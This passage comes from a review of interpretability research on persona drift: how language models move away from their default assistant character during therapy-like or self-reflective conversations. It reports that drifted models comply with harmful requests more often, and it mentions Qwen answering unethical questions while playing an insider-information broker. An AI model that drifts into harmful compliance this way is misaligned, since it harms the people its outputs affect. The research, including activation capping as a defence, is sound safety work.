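Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users who sought help with coding or writing, talked about emotional problems as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of each kind, of up to 15 turns, with each of the three models being tested. The tested models stayed near the default in coding and writing conversations. In the other two kinds, they moved steadily towards the role end of the axis, a movement the researchers call persona drift.

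| Messages that keep the model near the default | Messages that lead to drift |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of single messages by using an embedding model to turn each of about 15,000 user messages into a vector. A linear regression on these vectors explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response lay on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before.

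The regression doesn't fully separate the effect of a message from that of the earlier turns. It pooled all four kinds of conversation, so a message could predict the position just by showing that the conversation was about code. The simulated users also reacted to what the model had written, so their messages partly reflected the earlier turns. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after different histories.

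One conversation suggests that ordinary requests can bring a model back to its default character. Qwen had agreed to play a broker of insider information and had answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

Models can drift from their default character even while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they presented themselves. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's manner. Models can also drift from characters they are assigned. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight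 rounds of conversation with itself.

Drift matters for safety because models far from the default comply with harmful requests more often. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance along the axis doesn't show what kind of character has replaced the assistant. This is also a reason not to treat the factuality reversals in role-play as simple movement along the axis.

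The researchers then kept the hidden states within a normal range by raising any that fell below a floor near the assistant's typical position. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful role by nearly 60 per cent, or roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's summary, with little effect on ability test scores. The default works well as a reference point here because the aim is to preserve the assistant's behaviour, and the default doesn't need to be neutral for that.

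### A different list of roles

The role mean depends on which roles the researchers choose, just as an emotion mean depends on the list of emotions. The figure of 0.03 is even more sensitive to that choice, because it depends on the two most extreme roles. If the roles run from 0 to 100 and the default is at 97, adding one role at 140 would put the default 0.31 of the range from the nearer end.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used the same 240 questions with a different list of 75 roles, which represent five levels of social scale, from individuals such as a worried parent to nations and global actors such as the president of the World Bank. They tested four models, including Qwen 3 32B. The main component now followed social scale, and in the two smaller models this direction had a cosine of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. The default character was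 nearest the third level in three models and nearest the fourth in Llama 3.1 8B.

The third of five levels isn't the midpoint, however. The table shows how far the average role at each level lies along the direction from the first level to the fifth.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 46% | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 49% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

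The default therefore leans towards large institutions in both models, and in the Llama model it may be close to the average for the highest level. Individual roles extend beyond these averages, so the default isn't necessarily near an end of the whole range. Qin and colleagues' results show that changing the list of roles can change both the main direction in a persona space and the default's position along it. Lu and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, and they recommend computing the axis from the default and the role mean because the first component might not separate the assistant from other roles in every model.

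### A starting point instead of a midpoint

The default could still be the state from which a model builds its other characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Gemma-3-4B by using sparse autoencoder features to compare the default assistant with four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

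The personas kept many of the assistant's features and added others for their own style and subject matter. For example, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of the responses from the assistant and from each persona. Nearly all the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2 per cent of the stories. The chat format alone can't explain the overlap between the assistant and the personas, because the stories used that format too. But four personas are a small sample, and the researchers describe their axis from assistant to personas as a measuring scale rather than the only correct direction.

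They also found features that seem to switch the model from describing a character to speaking as one. The more influential of two such features was active in 4.3 per cent of the assistant's responses, 45 per cent of the teacher's and nearly all of those from the other three personas. The assistant's figure rose to as much as 23 per cent when users expressed stress. In longer conversations, Gemma switched to speaking as the character at once, while Llama-3.1-8B did so gradually over several turns.

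*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that the default character can also serve as a baseline. Llama-3.1-70B played 22 personas, each of which summarised 30 news articles in one sentence. The model then judged, as each persona in turn, whether it had written the summaries. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, its answers depended on how uncertain it was about the text's next tokens as that persona, relative to its uncertainty as the assistant.

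G. then used every other persona as the reference in place of the assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the assistant was among the three best references out of 23. For personas that resembled the assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. The default assistant is therefore a useful reference for some personas but not all. These are correlations, and G. did not identify the mechanism behind them.

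An analyst can also define the default as zero. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, averaged each persona's states over 40 questions and subtracted the average for a prompt without a persona. This puts the default at zero without changing the distances between personas.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the distance between personas predicts which of two personas behaves more like a third. Straight-line distance was right in 61 to 62 per cent of cases, and distance along paths through observed personas in 66 to 68 per cent. These results suggest that a straight axis is only an approximation. However, the second measure also gave more weight to directions in which personas rarely differ, so curvature isn't the only reason for the improvement. If persona space is curved, the average of many roles may lie where no actual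 role does.

### The default in other languages

The default character shifts even when nobody asks for a different one. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed an Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. In English, these roles and questions gave nearly the same axis as the full set (cosine 0.964). The table groups the other languages by their share of a large collection of web pages.

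| Share of web pages | Average cosine with the English axis | Responses that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.85 | 82% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 0.78 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.58 | 38% |

The lowest cosine was 0.378, for Swahili. Random variation explains little of this low value, because two separate runs agreed at 0.886 in Swahili and at 0.969 in English. Noise of that size would lower a true cosine only from about 0.41 to 0.38.

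Yoo and colleagues also measured each language's default along the English axis. In all 30 other languages, the average default state lay below the floor that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Keeping the states above that floor would therefore alter ordinary responses in every language except English.

Part of this difference may be unrelated to character. If every Swahili state differs from its English counterpart by the same vector, and that vector points partly towards the role end of the English axis, the Swahili default will look less like an assistant. Measuring the length of each language's own axis avoids this problem, because a shift common to the default and the roles cancels out. These axes were also shorter in languages with less web text, so the default does lie closer to the role mean in those languages. Chinese is an exception, with the longest axis of all (28.3, compared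 with 23.2 for English) but a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis.
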